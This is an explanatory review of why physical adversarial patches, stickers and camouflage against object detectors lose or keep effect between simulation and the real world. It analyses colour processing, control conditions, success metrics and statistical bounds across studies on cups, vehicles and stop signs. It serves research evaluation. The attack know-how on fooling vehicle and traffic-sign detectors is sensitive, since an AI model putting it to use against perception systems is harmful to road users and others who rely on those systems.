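# Why adversarial examples change outcome between digital simulation and the physical world: colour, reflection and white balance

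## What a digital test of an adversarial placement leaves out

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Much of the research concerns vision models, the neural networks that label photographs or locate objects in them. In the classic form, an attacker takes an image x that the model f labels correctly and adds a change δ to its pixels. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 94 attacks, defines the attacker's problem as finding the smallest δ for which f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). The size of δ can be measured by L0, the number of pixels that differ; L2, the straight-line distance between the two images as lists of numbers; or L∞, the largest change at any one pixel. A person sees no difference between the images if δ is small enough.

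An attacker needs access to the image file to add δ. Someone who can only change the scene in front of the camera lacks that access, and cannot make a precise change of one part in a hundred at every pixel either. They can instead place an adversarial patch in the scene, which is a bounded pattern optimised to make a model fail. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method, which does not try to keep the change invisible. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes the attacker as limited to one region but able to change the colours inside it with little or no restriction. Brown and colleagues printed their patch on a standard colour printer and put it on a table next to a banana. An image classifier that had given "banana" 97% confidence then gave "toaster" 99%.

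An adversarial placement is the attacker's whole choice of which pattern, colour or object goes where in a scene. Position matters as well as pattern, as *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) notes, and Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared printed sheets on a car's roof with strips around the car. A placement need not involve a computed pattern. It could be an orange square, seven centimetres on a side, stuck to a cup that a camera photographs for an object detector. The size is realistic, since Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, put optimised patches of that size over a real cup and reduced the detector's average confidence in it from 0.78 to zero. A flat orange square, however, offers far fewer ways to disturb a detector than their pattern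 did.

### What a detector returns, and how testers score it

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a position in the image, a class label such as "cup", and a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the box is to hold an object of that class. Some detectors, including the widely used YOLOv3, also compute an objectness score for whether the box holds any object. The user sets a threshold, often 0.5, and the software discards every box below it. So the cup can vanish from the output even though the network's response to it has only weakened. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026), a study of patches for vehicles under an overhead camera, shows simulated examples in which the vehicles' scores fell from 0.57–0.90 to 0.42–0.49, just below the threshold.

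Attack success rate is the share of cases the model gets wrong with the placement, out of those it gets right without it. Suppose the detector finds the cup in 90 of 100 photographs, then misses it in 27 of those 90 when the square is added. The rate is 27/90, or 30%, and excludes the ten photographs in which the detector missed the cup without the square. For a case to count, Shrestha and colleagues require the detector to find the object without the placement, with a confidence of at least 0.5 and a box whose overlap with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together. If no case qualifies, they report the rate as undefined rather than zero, because there are no correct detections for the placement to disrupt.

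Even a correctly measured success rate can mislead, because any object stuck to a cup hides part of it, which can itself cause a detector to fail. A size-matched control, an unoptimised object of the same size in the same position, measures this effect. For one detector in simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, the optimised patch succeeded in 5.3% of cases and the control in 4.9%, so the pattern accounted for almost none of the patch's success.

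Mean average precision (mAP) gives testers one figure for a detector's performance on a whole set of images. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, so varying the threshold traces a curve of precision against recall. The area under that curve is the average precision for one class, and the mean over all classes is the mAP. A strong attack lowers the mAP. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* reports that DPatch, an early 40-by-40-pixel patch against object detectors, reduced it from 65.7% to zero, but only in a digital test.

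Measures of a patch's success can disagree, so a claim that a patch "works" means little unless it names the measure. Woo and Lee optimised one roof patch with simulated weather and another without. In their digital test, the weather patch was the stronger attack by mAP, leaving the detector with 4.1% against 6.0% for the other patch. But it reduced objectness scores less, by an average of 54% against 73%.

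### The formula behind the usual digital test

For a digital test nobody has to make a sticker. The tester photographs the bare cup and lets software compute

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·T(p)

Here x is the photograph without the placement, and p is the pattern, which for the orange square is a single colour repeated. T scales, turns and shifts p so that it sits over the cup in the picture. The mask m is an image the same size as x, with the value 1 where the square covers the scene, 0 everywhere else and fractions along the edge. The dot means multiplication pixel by pixel, and x' is the image that goes to the model. Brown and colleagues write the same operation as A(p, x, l, t), with the location l and the transformations t as separate inputs. Shrestha and colleagues use the form above and add two functions, one that restricts the pattern to printable colours and coarse detail, and one that varies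 print and light at random.

In the plain formula, x' equals x where m is 0, so the rest of the picture keeps its original values. The pasted square casts no shadow, reflects no orange light onto the cup and does not alter the camera's exposure. Where m is 1, x' equals T(p), so the photograph has no effect on those pixels. If the file colour is (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) in red, green and blue, the model receives those same values whether the photographer took the picture at noon or under a kitchen lamp. Some software steps may still follow, such as Woo and Lee's resizing of every image to 256 by 256 pixels, but the tester knows these steps and can repeat them exactly.

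This exactness is also the attraction of the method. The tester runs one image twice, with the square and without, and any difference in the output comes from the square. Photographs can't be compared this way because they differ even when the scene stays the same. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, pointed three cameras at an unchanging laboratory scene and took pictures 30 seconds apart; on average 78% of the pixels differed from one picture to the next. Most of those differences may be tiny, since the count includes any change at all. In their outdoor tests, Woo and Lee compared the average score over all frames with the printed patch to the average over all frames without it, instead of using matched pairs.

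### From the file to the model

In a physical test, somebody builds the placement, puts it into a real scene and photographs it. The colour of the square then passes through seven stages and can change at each.

1. File colour: the pattern starts as three numbers per pixel, and software that assumes a different colour profile turns the same three numbers into a different colour.
2. Printed or chosen material: a printer reaches only the colours that its inks and paper allow and substitutes others for the rest, while a ready-made orange object has whatever orange its maker gave it.
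3. Light: sun, shade and lamps differ in strength and in their mix of wavelengths, so one and the same print sends different light towards the camera.
4. Surface: gloss adds a mirror-like reflection of the lamp or the sky on top of the print's own colour, and texture spreads that reflection out.
5. Lens and sensor: the lens blurs and scatters light, and the sensor weighs the wavelengths through its own colour filters, adds noise and cuts off whatever exceeds its maximum.
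6. Image signal processor: the camera's hardware or software builds a finished colour picture from the sensor readings, rescales the channels to offset the colour of the light (white balance), and then adjusts contrast, sharpens and compresses.
7. Model: resizing blends neighbouring colours once more, and the network's response to the colours that finally arrive settles the outcome.

Published explanations of the gap between digital and physical tests mention parts of this chain. *TRAP* (2026) attributes the gap to printing, camera capture and lighting, while *AdvScene* (2026) gives a longer list that includes viewpoint and distance. Simulations also cover parts of the chain. The random print-and-light function of Shrestha and colleagues varies the inks, the printed sheet's reflectance and gloss, and the illumination (stages two to four), but it does not include the camera's colour processing.

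A tester who wants to imitate any of these stages in software has to know what kind of numbers an image holds. A sensor's reading is close to proportional to the light: twice the light gives twice the reading, up to the maximum. Values with this property are linear. Ordinary image files hold encoded values, which follow a curve that spends more of the available steps on dark tones, where people notice small differences more easily. The usual curve belongs to sRGB, an international standard of 1999. For an encoded value v between 0 and 1, the linear value L is

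L = v / 12.92, if v is at most 0.04045

L = ((v + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4, if v is larger

and the same equations, solved for v, lead back from light to file.

Light adds and multiplies in linear values, so the same arithmetic on encoded values generally gives a different answer. The orange square's encoded (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) is (0.604, 0.133, 0.033) in linear values. If somebody draws a curtain and halves the light on the cup, the linear values halve to (0.302, 0.066, 0.017), which the camera encodes as (0.586, 0.286, 0.136) if it makes no adjustment of its own. A tester who imitates the curtain by halving the encoded values gets (0.4, 0.2, 0.1), which is far too dark. Those values correspond to 22% of the original light in the red channel and 30% in the blue, so the hue has changed as well.

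### Which way the outcome moves

A pattern often loses force on its way through the seven stages, but some printed patches keep working. Biton and colleagues open with a cup that a detector found with confidence 1.0 when bare, 0.4 with a patch pasted on digitally, and 1.0 with the same patch applied as a sticker. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes 540 phone photographs covering 30 types of patch, five light levels, three distances and a wide range of angles. In these, printed patches still defeated a detector that had no defence.

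The ranking of attacks can change too. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) tests one of the simplest physical processes, printing ballots and then scanning them. In the digital files, the strongest attacks were those that limit the change by L2 or L∞. After printing and scanning, an attack that limits the sum of all the pixel changes (L1) was the strongest on three of the four models. Attacks whose noise was reproduced more faithfully were not more successful. This is evidence against treating the physical result as the digital result minus some damage. Faithful colour reproduction makes a digital test more predictive without, by itself, making an attack stronger.

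A placement that fails on the screen can still succeed on the table. Suppose the cup scores 0.55, above the threshold, with the orange square pasted in digitally, and 0.48, below it, with the real square in a dim corner. The digital test records a failure and the physical test a success, but the dim corner alone may have lowered the score. Only a test with a control square in the same corner would show whether it did. A placement can also raise the score, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants. In one of the simulated examples from Shrestha and colleagues, the detector scored a vehicle higher with a patch on it than without.

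Besides colour, the camera's angle and distance change between a digital test and a physical one, and so does the shape of the surface if the material bends. Software can simulate some of these changes fairly well. Schack and colleagues rotated a patch in front of a camera and repeated the rotations digitally. In both settings, the patch worked up to about 40° around two axes and failed beyond 20° around the third, though the digital patch had a stronger effect throughout. Their digital and physical results for colour changes did not match in this way, even after they had fitted the digital adjustment to the photographs.

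Geometry can also affect colour. A tilt can bring the reflection of a lamp into the camera's view, and a bend leaves one side of the square in shade. Distance mixes colours because the sensor averages the light from everything a pixel covers. The two-metre decal of Shrestha and colleagues has 256 pattern elements along each side, and at their working height one image pixel spans 5.6 centimetres of it, or about seven elements. If the pattern were a fine chequerboard of pure red and pure green, the average would be (0.5, 0.5, 0) in linear values and (0.735, 0.735, 0) in the finished file, a yellow absent from the pattern. Averaging the file's numbers directly would give (0.5, 0.5, 0), a much darker olive.

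## How much results change when a placement is built

Measuring the gap for a patch requires a digital and a physical result for the same pattern, on the same object, from the same model. Biton and colleagues collected both for a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant. They optimised patches for each object against two detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN (an older design that proposes regions of the image and then labels them), and pasted them into photographs. They then printed the same patches as stickers on a professional press costing about $35,000, and photographed the objects from half a metre away with the camera used during optimisation.

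Averaged over objects and detectors, confidence was 0.97 for the bare objects, 0.66 with the patch pasted in digitally and 0.90 with it printed. The pasted patch lowered confidence by 0.31 and the printed one by 0.07, about 23% as much. The figure was 20% for YOLOv3 and 24% for Faster R-CNN.

Few of the objects behaved like the average, though. These are the YOLOv3 scores:

| Object | Bare | Patch pasted in | Patch printed | Share of the drop that survived |
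|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 13% |
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 6% |
| Bottle | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 3% |
| Cup | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 53% |
| Potted plant | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.87 | none (the score rose) |

The sticker lowered YOLOv3's confidence in the cup by 0.39. The other four scores did not fall on average, so the cup accounts for the whole average physical effect on this detector. The cup also lost the most with Faster R-CNN, falling from 1.00 to 0.85, while no other object lost more than 0.05. Applying the 23% to a new object would probably overestimate or underestimate the effect.

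The size of the gap also depends on the measure. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the pasted patches made YOLOv3 miss the cup and the plant, so they succeeded in two of the ten combinations of object and detector. The printed patches succeeded in none, because the lowest confidence score was 0.58. The attack success rate therefore fell from 20% to zero, even though nearly a quarter of the effect on confidence remained.

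Biton and colleagues used the default settings of a standard attack library, and their comparison motivates a method that optimises patches with a projector in the real scene. The 23% figure therefore applies to off-the-shelf patches. Patches tuned to the printer and camera used in the test might have kept more of their effect.

Between the pasted and printed versions of a patch, the largest difference at any one pixel averaged 221 on a scale of 255, compared with 75 between successive photographs of an unchanging scene. Some of that difference is surely colour error, but a hard edge one pixel out of line can also produce a difference this large.

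### What any sticker would have done

The comparison didn't include a plain sticker of the same size, so part of each drop may come from covering the object. If a plain sticker had lowered average confidence by 0.03 in both settings, the pattern itself would account for a drop of 0.28 in the digital test and 0.04 in the physical one. The physical drop would then be 14% of the digital drop instead of 23%.

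Shrestha and colleagues ran a control with every attack in their simulations of vehicles seen from above. They took the ordinary cargo marking on which they had based their decal, pasted it at the same size onto the same vehicles, and subtracted:

net success = success rate with the optimised decal − success rate with the control

For the decal that they had restricted to colours measured from their own printer, the four detectors gave these results:

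| Detector | Optimised decal | Control | Control as a share of raw success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 5.3% | 4.9% | 92% |
| YOLOv8n | 4.1% | 3.7% | 90% |
| RetinaNet | 5.1% | 3.4% | 67% |
| Faster R-CNN | 2.9% | 1.1% | 38% |

Shrestha and colleagues put the control's share between one half and nine tenths. That is about right for three of the detectors, but the share for Faster R-CNN is only a little over a third. A second decal, which was not limited to colours the printer could reproduce, gave shares of 59% to 72% for those three detectors and 34% for Faster R-CNN. All these figures come from 2,534 simulated images of only three vehicles, so the differences between detectors may not hold for other traffic.

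Results differed for segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. On one of them, DeepLabv3-R101, the optimised decal succeeded in 76.8% of cases and the control in 17.3%, so most of the success came from the pattern. However, the model found only 27% of the vehicles even when they were bare.

The choice of control matters as well. On a segmentation model called SegFormer-B0, the optimised decal succeeded in 12.7% of cases and the cargo marking in 0.1%, for a net success of 12.6 points. A plain grey square of the same size succeeded in 8.2%. With the square as the control, the net success would be 4.5 points. Neither choice is wrong, but they answer different questions: how much the optimisation added to this design, and how much the decal achieves beyond what a blank sheet would. An attacker with a blank sheet to hand would care about the second. (A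 flat orange square on a cup is close to being a control already.)

Woo and Lee used random patterns as controls in the digital tests of their aerial patches. Their detector had an mAP of 56.2% without a patch, 20.0% with a random pattern on the car's roof and 6.0% with an optimised one, so the random pattern had 72% of the optimised pattern's effect. For objectness scores the share was only 40%, because the random pattern reduced them by 29% and the optimised one by 73%. Woo and Lee conclude that the optimised patterns, and not mere occlusion, caused most of the loss in performance, but for the roof patch only the objectness scores support this.

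### Zero successes in 21 pairs of photographs

Shrestha and colleagues also printed their decal, stuck it to two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from above. They took 24 pairs of pictures under three kinds of lighting. Each pair shows the same vehicle from the same position, seconds apart, with and without the decal.

A scale model can stand in for a full-size vehicle if it is photographed from proportionally closer. An object of length L at distance d covers fL/d pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels, so shrinking L and d by the same factor leaves the image the same size. From the known length of each model, the researchers calculated the altitude at which a real vehicle would have looked as large. In 21 of the 24 pairs, this altitude was within the 19 to 63 metres used in their simulations. The detector found the vehicle in all 21 of these pairs, both with and without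 the decal.

Zero successes in 21 attempts do not mean that the true success rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of no success in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^21 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133

Any success rate above 13.3% would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time, so the trial is evidence against rates that high. Shrestha and colleagues compare this bound with a simulated rate of 12.1%, which is below it. If the printed decal worked exactly that well, the chance of no success would be 0.879^21, or about 7%, so that result would be unlikely but quite possible. They accept that their trial cannot show whether the decal lost all of its effect or none of it.

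Even this bound is too tight, because the calculation assumes 21 independent attempts, but the 21 pairs come from only seven camera poses. If the decal fails from one position under one lamp, it will probably fail from there under another lamp too. Shrestha and colleagues treat the seven poses as the independent units when they analyse changes in confidence, but not when they calculate the bound. With n = 7, the bound becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/7), or about 0.35, and a true success rate of 0.121 would give no successes about 41% of the time. The right bound lies between those for 7 and 21 independent attempts, depending on how alike pictures from the same pose are.

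The 0.121 is also hard to trace, because Shrestha and colleagues do not name the model it belongs to and none of their tables contains it. They call it the simulated rate for a camera looking almost straight down, but it does not match SegFormer-B0, for which they report 0.289 within ten degrees of straight down. It does not match any of the four detectors either, since their rates stay at or below 0.11 at every angle. The photographs they reproduce show boxes from RetinaNet, whose simulated rate with this decal was 0.051.

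If 0.051 is the proper comparison, the physical result is unsurprising. A decal that worked as well in print as in simulation would have no successes in 21 independent attempts a third of the time, and none in seven attempts more than two thirds of the time. Ruling out a rate of 0.051 would take 58 independent attempts without a success, compared with 24 for a rate of 0.121. Shrestha and colleagues suggest about a hundred pairs for a follow-up. They could not run the comparison with a segmentation model instead, because theirs outlined the bare vehicle well enough in only 5 of the 24 pictures.

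The session did produce one success, among the three pairs outside the altitude range. The camera was at its closest there, and the vehicle's score fell from 0.570 to 0.356. Shrestha and colleagues fairly excluded it because of the altitude, not the outcome. Including it would give one success in 23 usable pairs, or 4%, close to RetinaNet's 5% in simulation. But one success is weak evidence, and without a picture of the control decal from the same spot, nobody knows whether the pattern contributed to the drop.

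Confidence scores can reveal an effect too weak to cross the threshold. Over the 21 pairs, the decal lowered confidence by an average of 0.024, with a 95% interval of 0.001 to 0.067, which narrowly excludes zero. But one pose, where confidence fell by 0.150, accounts for nearly all of this drop. Changes in the other six poses ranged from a rise of 0.0002 to a drop of 0.011. The researchers treat the one pose as an anomaly.

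### Patches for overhead cameras

The trial with model vehicles leaves the question open, so the other overhead tests matter more. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a much larger one. The researchers hired a drone photographer to follow a Jeep around a desert property in California, mostly from 400 feet up, and collected 22 video sequences with and without printed patches in the scene. They ran four versions of Faster R-CNN on the footage, one trained on everyday photographs and three that they had trained further on satellite, aircraft or drone images. Although the patches had been optimised under random rotation, scaling, shifting and brightness changes, the researchers call the physical attacks "entirely ineffective".

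That failure has several possible causes besides colour. The desert sun produced glare on the Jeep, the wheels threw up dust that altered the patch's appearance in the image, and trees sometimes hid part of the vehicle. The patches came from existing collections of overhead pictures, so the landscape, camera and scale were also new. Hartnett and colleagues chose this mismatch because they expect users to run models outside their training conditions. It makes the test more realistic, but also makes the result much harder to attribute to any one stage between the file and the model. They add that some of their evaluations were qualitative and that they did not explore the possible settings systematically.

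A useful proposed standard for success is that a patch should do better than print-outs of other objects or textures, and better than cheap existing methods, such as a plastic sheet for a stop sign.

Woo and Lee's 2026 result was more favourable to the attacker. They printed their roof patch at 1,189 by 841 millimetres, put it on cars of three colours and filmed from a building about 40 metres high and from a drone at about 60 metres. At the street below the building, the patch reduced the detector's usual objectness score by 66% to 80%. In digital tests at the same street, their two roof patches had reduced it by 73% and 54%. The digital and physical figures are slightly different averages, but on these numbers the roof patch was no less effective when built.

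The strips around the car were the stronger attack in the digital test, with reductions of 86% and 79%, but they lost strength when printed. The printed strips produced reductions of 57% on one car and 25% on another. Woo and Lee suggest that strips on the ground depend on their exact position relative to the car, which small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disturb, whereas a sheet on the roof moves with the car. If they are right, geometry caused most of this gap, since both placements were printed by the same process.

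Shrestha and colleagues cite both studies as agreeing in direction with their own null result. In Woo and Lee's study, only the strips agree with it. The roof placement, which is closest to Shrestha and colleagues' decal, transferred well.

This success also calls for caution because the physical tests had no random pattern as a control, and in the digital tests a random pattern on the roof had already cut objectness by 29%. The 5,225 frames of street footage are only about three and a half minutes of video at 25 frames per second, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. At a car park, which had no matching digital test, the roof patch left between 21% and 75% of the score. In the caption to their physical results, Woo and Lee also cite a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, who had put patches on and near cars for an overhead detector, so it is safer not to count the two studies as independent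 confirmations.

### A whole car in adversarial film

A patch covers a small part of a vehicle. Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, a preprint without peer review, wrapped a Peugeot 307 in patterned matte film and photographed it outdoors from all sides. They had the same camouflage in simulation and on a scale model, so their results cover three settings. They report the miss rate, the share of vehicles in the pictures that a detector fails to find, here with a low confidence threshold of 0.25. Each cell gives the rate for the ordinary vehicle and then for the camouflaged one:

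| Detector | Simulation | Scale model | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.8% → 59.5% | 31.6% → 19.8% | 3.9% → 17.0% |
| YOLOv8 | 29.2% → 63.2% | 39.7% → 47.3% | 4.7% → 10.5% |
| RT-DETR | 13.1% → 63.3% | 32.8% → 62.8% | 0.0% → 2.5% |

The camouflage raised YOLOv5's miss rate by 31 points in simulation and 13 on the real car, so 43% of the effect remained. For YOLOv8, 17% remained, and for RT-DETR, a newer type of detector, 5%. Di and colleagues describe the effect as weakening steadily from simulation to the scale model to the car. The miss rates do not quite fit that description, because YOLOv5 missed the camouflaged scale model less often than the plain one.

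The real photographs were also easier for YOLOv5 before anyone applied film. It missed only 4% of the ordinary vehicles in them, compared with 29% in the simulation. One way to allow for this is to compare the fraction of detections lost. In simulation, the share of vehicles found fell from 71.2% to 40.5%, a relative loss of 43%. On the real car, it fell from 96.1% to 83.0%, a relative loss of 14%. By this measure, about a third of the effect survived, rather than the 43% obtained by comparing the drops in percentage points.

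Two other detectors, SSD and Faster R-CNN, missed the wrapped car slightly less often than the bare one, but their average precision still fell, by 1.0 and 5.4 points respectively.

Other factors could explain both the effect and its weakness. The researchers had optimised the pattern against YOLOv3 for a different car, and had to stretch, cut and blend it to fit the Peugeot. They then used software to enlarge it from a design meant for a 1:24 model. Fitting the film took about a week, so the photographs of the bare and wrapped car come from different days. The experiment also didn't include a car in an ordinary patterned wrap, and bright random shapes on a Peugeot might occasionally confuse a detector too.

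Di and colleagues took another 200 pictures of the wrapped car between late afternoon and twilight. YOLOv5 missed the car in 7.6% of them, less than half its daytime rate. The team concludes that dim light weakens the camouflage by hiding its detail, which could be true. But Faster R-CNN missed the wrapped car in only 0.5% of the evening pictures, whereas it had missed the bare car in 13.6% of the daytime ones. The evening pictures must have been easier for some reason unrelated to the film, and there are no evening results for the bare car to test the team's explanation against.

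The camouflage looked more effective from a drone. In 26 overhead pictures, various detectors labelled the car a snowboard, a mobile phone or a bottle. But Di and colleagues give no rates for these pictures and no results for the bare car from above. Their detectors were trained on COCO, a large collection of mostly everyday photographs, and may well struggle with any car seen from that angle.

### Traffic signs

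Stop signs are easier to test because they are flat and cheap to print. D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, used a small self-driving test vehicle and patches that a generative network had made to look like natural images. The patches lowered the detector's confidence in the stop sign across the distances, patch sizes and positions tested. By that measure they worked physically, but the result doesn't show whether the vehicle would have driven past the sign, since confidence can fall a long way and stay above the threshold, as it did for the cup.

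*RACF* (2026), which tested a defence on a vehicle of the same family, comes closer to what matters on a road because it involved braking. The vehicle braked once it had accumulated enough detections of the sign, and the experimenters overlaid a patch for between half a second and three seconds while the vehicle should have been braking. In preliminary runs, the attack's success depended mainly on the share of the sign that the patch covered. If coverage matters that much, a patch test on a sign could be measuring mostly coverage unless it includes a control patch of the same size.

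A control matters less when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, because a blank sticker would seldom turn a stop sign into one specific other sign. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) describes tests in which a camera approached printed signs on a white wall as a car would. None of the six models ever mistook the unaltered stop sign for the attacker's target class. Conspicuous alterations succeeded more often than faint ones. The researchers thought the faintness might explain why the faint alterations did poorly in the physical tests, but they had no explanation for the difference between the digital and physical results.

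The boldest claim of success comes from *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), which reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign reader in real driving conditions, although the attackers had no access to the reader's internal workings. Such a result matters even without a matching digital test, because it shows that at least one production system could fail in this way at the time.

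Failed physical attacks support narrower conclusions than successful ones. The results from Hartnett and colleagues' desert patches are evidence only about those patches, the four models tested and the light that day, and a better attacker might have done better. Failed trials therefore can't show that physical attacks are impossible, however many there are, though a few sound successes are enough to show that they are possible. Success rates are needed to establish how often physical attacks work and how much weaker they are than their digital versions, and a few striking successes or failures don't provide them.

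### What a test has to record

A claim about a gap compares two effects, so it needs five kinds of image for every scene: the bare object, the object with the placement pasted in, with a control pasted in, with the placement built, and with the control built. The tester should paste into bare photographs from the same session. Otherwise the digital and the physical test start from different baselines, as they did for the Peugeot. Write D for the digital success rates and P for the physical ones:

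gap = (D_placement − D_control) − (P_placement − P_control)

Suppose an optimised sticker on the cup succeeds 40% of the time in digital tests and 25% in physical ones, while a plain square succeeds 15% of the time in both. Net success, which is the sticker's rate minus the plain square's, falls by 15 points, from 25 to 10, so two fifths of the attack's effect survives. The raw success rate also falls by 15 points, but comparing 25% with 40% would make the surviving share look like five eighths.

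A gap of 15 points is hard to establish. If each of the four rates came from 100 independent cases, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −1 to 31 points, so even 400 cases would not quite rule out a gap of zero. Using the same scenes for all four conditions usually narrows the interval, because a difficult scene then affects all four equally. Taking more frames from the same position hardly narrows it, so the tester has to report the number of separate scenes, positions and objects as well as the number of pictures.

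The record should also include every confidence score for each object. Only the separate scores from Biton and colleagues make it possible to see that one cup produced the whole average effect on YOLOv3. The tester should set the threshold and the rules for excluding pictures before looking at the results, and should state which model produced each rate. Alternating between the bare, control and placement conditions during the session keeps a passing cloud from affecting one condition more than the others.

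To identify the cause of a gap, the tester also needs to know what colours reached the model, which means keeping the original file and the finished photographs, and recording the details of the printer, material, light and camera settings. The tester can then measure the colours of the real sticker in the photograph, digitally paste a sticker with those colours into the bare picture at the same position and size, and run the model again. If the result now agrees with the physical one, the change of colour was enough to produce the gap. If the pasted sticker still works much better than the real one, something else caused most of the gap, such as blur, a curved surface or a shadow.

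## Why optimised placements are sensitive to small errors

A slight change of colour can reverse the result of a test if the placement only just succeeded in its digital form. Write s for the detector's confidence in the cup, c for the colour values of the orange square, and e for the errors that printing, light and camera add to them. For small errors,

s(c + e) ≈ s(c) + g·e

The gradient g lists how much the confidence changes per unit change in each colour value. Multiplying each entry by the error in that colour value and adding the results gives g·e.

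Suppose a square with the colour (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) lowers the cup's confidence to 0.48, just under the threshold of 0.5, and the gradient of the confidence with respect to that colour is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The real square reaches the model as (0.74, 0.43, 0.23), a slightly duller orange. The errors are −0.06, 0.03 and 0.03, so the confidence rises by 0.018 + 0.006 + 0.003 = 0.027, to 0.507, and the detector finds the cup again. If the digital confidence had been 0.30, the same error would have raised it to about 0.33 and the attack would still have succeeded. The opposite error, towards a more vivid orange, would have lowered the confidence from 0.48 to 0.453.

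A computed pattern has many more values, and the effect of an error depends on whether its parts add up or cancel. For example, a patch of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 colour values. Suppose every gradient entry has size 0.001 and every colour value is wrong by 0.01. If the errors have random signs, they mostly cancel and typically change the confidence score by about 0.002. If each error has the sign that raises the score, the score rises by 0.3.

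Fading produces errors of the second kind. The optimiser built the pattern by moving each value in the direction that lowers the confidence, so printing it at half the contrast halves every move and, to first order, halves the effect. A tint shifts all values the same way, so its effects on the confidence largely cancel in a fine pattern whose gradient entries have mixed signs, but not in a plain orange square, which is one colour throughout.

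### Choosing the placements that a simulator overrates

A large margin in the simulator would seem to protect against all this, but the margin may itself be an error. Suppose an optimiser compares 100 placements, each of which would lower the real cup's confidence by 0.30. The simulator's estimate for each one contains an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The estimates are right on average, but the optimiser picks the highest, and the largest of 100 such errors averages 2.51 standard deviations:

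expected overrating = 0.1 × 2.51 ≈ 0.25

The winning placement therefore seems to lower the confidence by 0.55. If the bare cup scores 0.97, the simulator predicts that the score will drop to 0.42 and the cup will be missed, but the real cup scores 0.67.

Picking the placement that appears best is still sensible when the placements differ in quality. If their real effects also vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the winner appears to beat the average placement by about 0.35, and on average half of that lead is real. The overestimate grows slowly as candidates are added, and with 10,000 equally good placements it would be 0.39.

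The errors are rarely independent, because similar placements go through the same simplified model of the printer and the light. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, each error has one part shared by all placements and one part specific to its own placement, and only the specific part affects which placement is chosen. The overrating due to selection therefore shrinks to 0.25 × √(1 − ρ), which is 0.18 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.08 for 0.9.

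Any error that all the placements share, however, remains in every score. A simulator that leaves out gloss might overrate all 100 placements by 0.2, and comparing them with one another would not reveal this. Scoring the top-scoring placement again under new random conditions corrects for luck in the first scoring, but not for errors that the simulator repeats each time.

The figure of 0.25 doesn't apply directly to an optimiser that follows a gradient, because the optimiser doesn't draw placements at random. It moves to wherever the simulated score improves, even where the score improves only because the simulator is wrong.

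### The first test with printed photographs

Both effects are visible in an early experiment that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio reported in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). They changed every pixel of ordinary photographs by at most ε on a 0 to 255 scale, printed the results on an office printer and photographed the pages with a handheld phone under normal indoor lighting. Software used codes in the corners of each page to crop and straighten the pictures, which then went to an image classifier.

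Kurakin and colleagues compared three ways of computing the change. The fast method changes every pixel once, by ε, in the direction that increases the model's error. The basic iterative method takes many steps of size 1 and recomputes the direction each time. The least-likely-class method also takes small steps, but towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability for the photograph.

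Their measure of damage is the destruction rate. Among images that the model labels correctly when clean and wrongly after the digital change, it is the share that the model labels correctly again after printing and photographing:

destruction rate = (right when clean, wrong as a file, right as a photo) / (right when clean, wrong as a file)

These are the results for ε = 16. The first three columns of figures are for randomly chosen images, and the last is for images where the model had been at least 80% confident in its wrong answer.

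| Method | Model's accuracy on files | Model's accuracy on photos | Destruction rate | Destruction rate, confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

The ranking of the three methods by strength reversed between files and photographs. The least-likely-class method was by far the strongest attack on files but the weakest on photographs, while the fast method was about equally strong on both.

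The last column distinguishes between the two explanations. If a confident error simply meant a wide margin, choosing images with confident errors should have lowered the destruction rate. It did for the fast method at all four values of ε tested (2, 4, 8 and 16), but it raised the rate for both iterative methods at all four. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods often reach very high confidence through subtle adjustments that are lost when the image is photographed, which is what the selection argument predicts. The contrast is less clear under a stricter definition of success, where the true class must be missing from the model's five best guesses, because choosing confident errors then also raised the destruction rate for the fast method at three of the four values.

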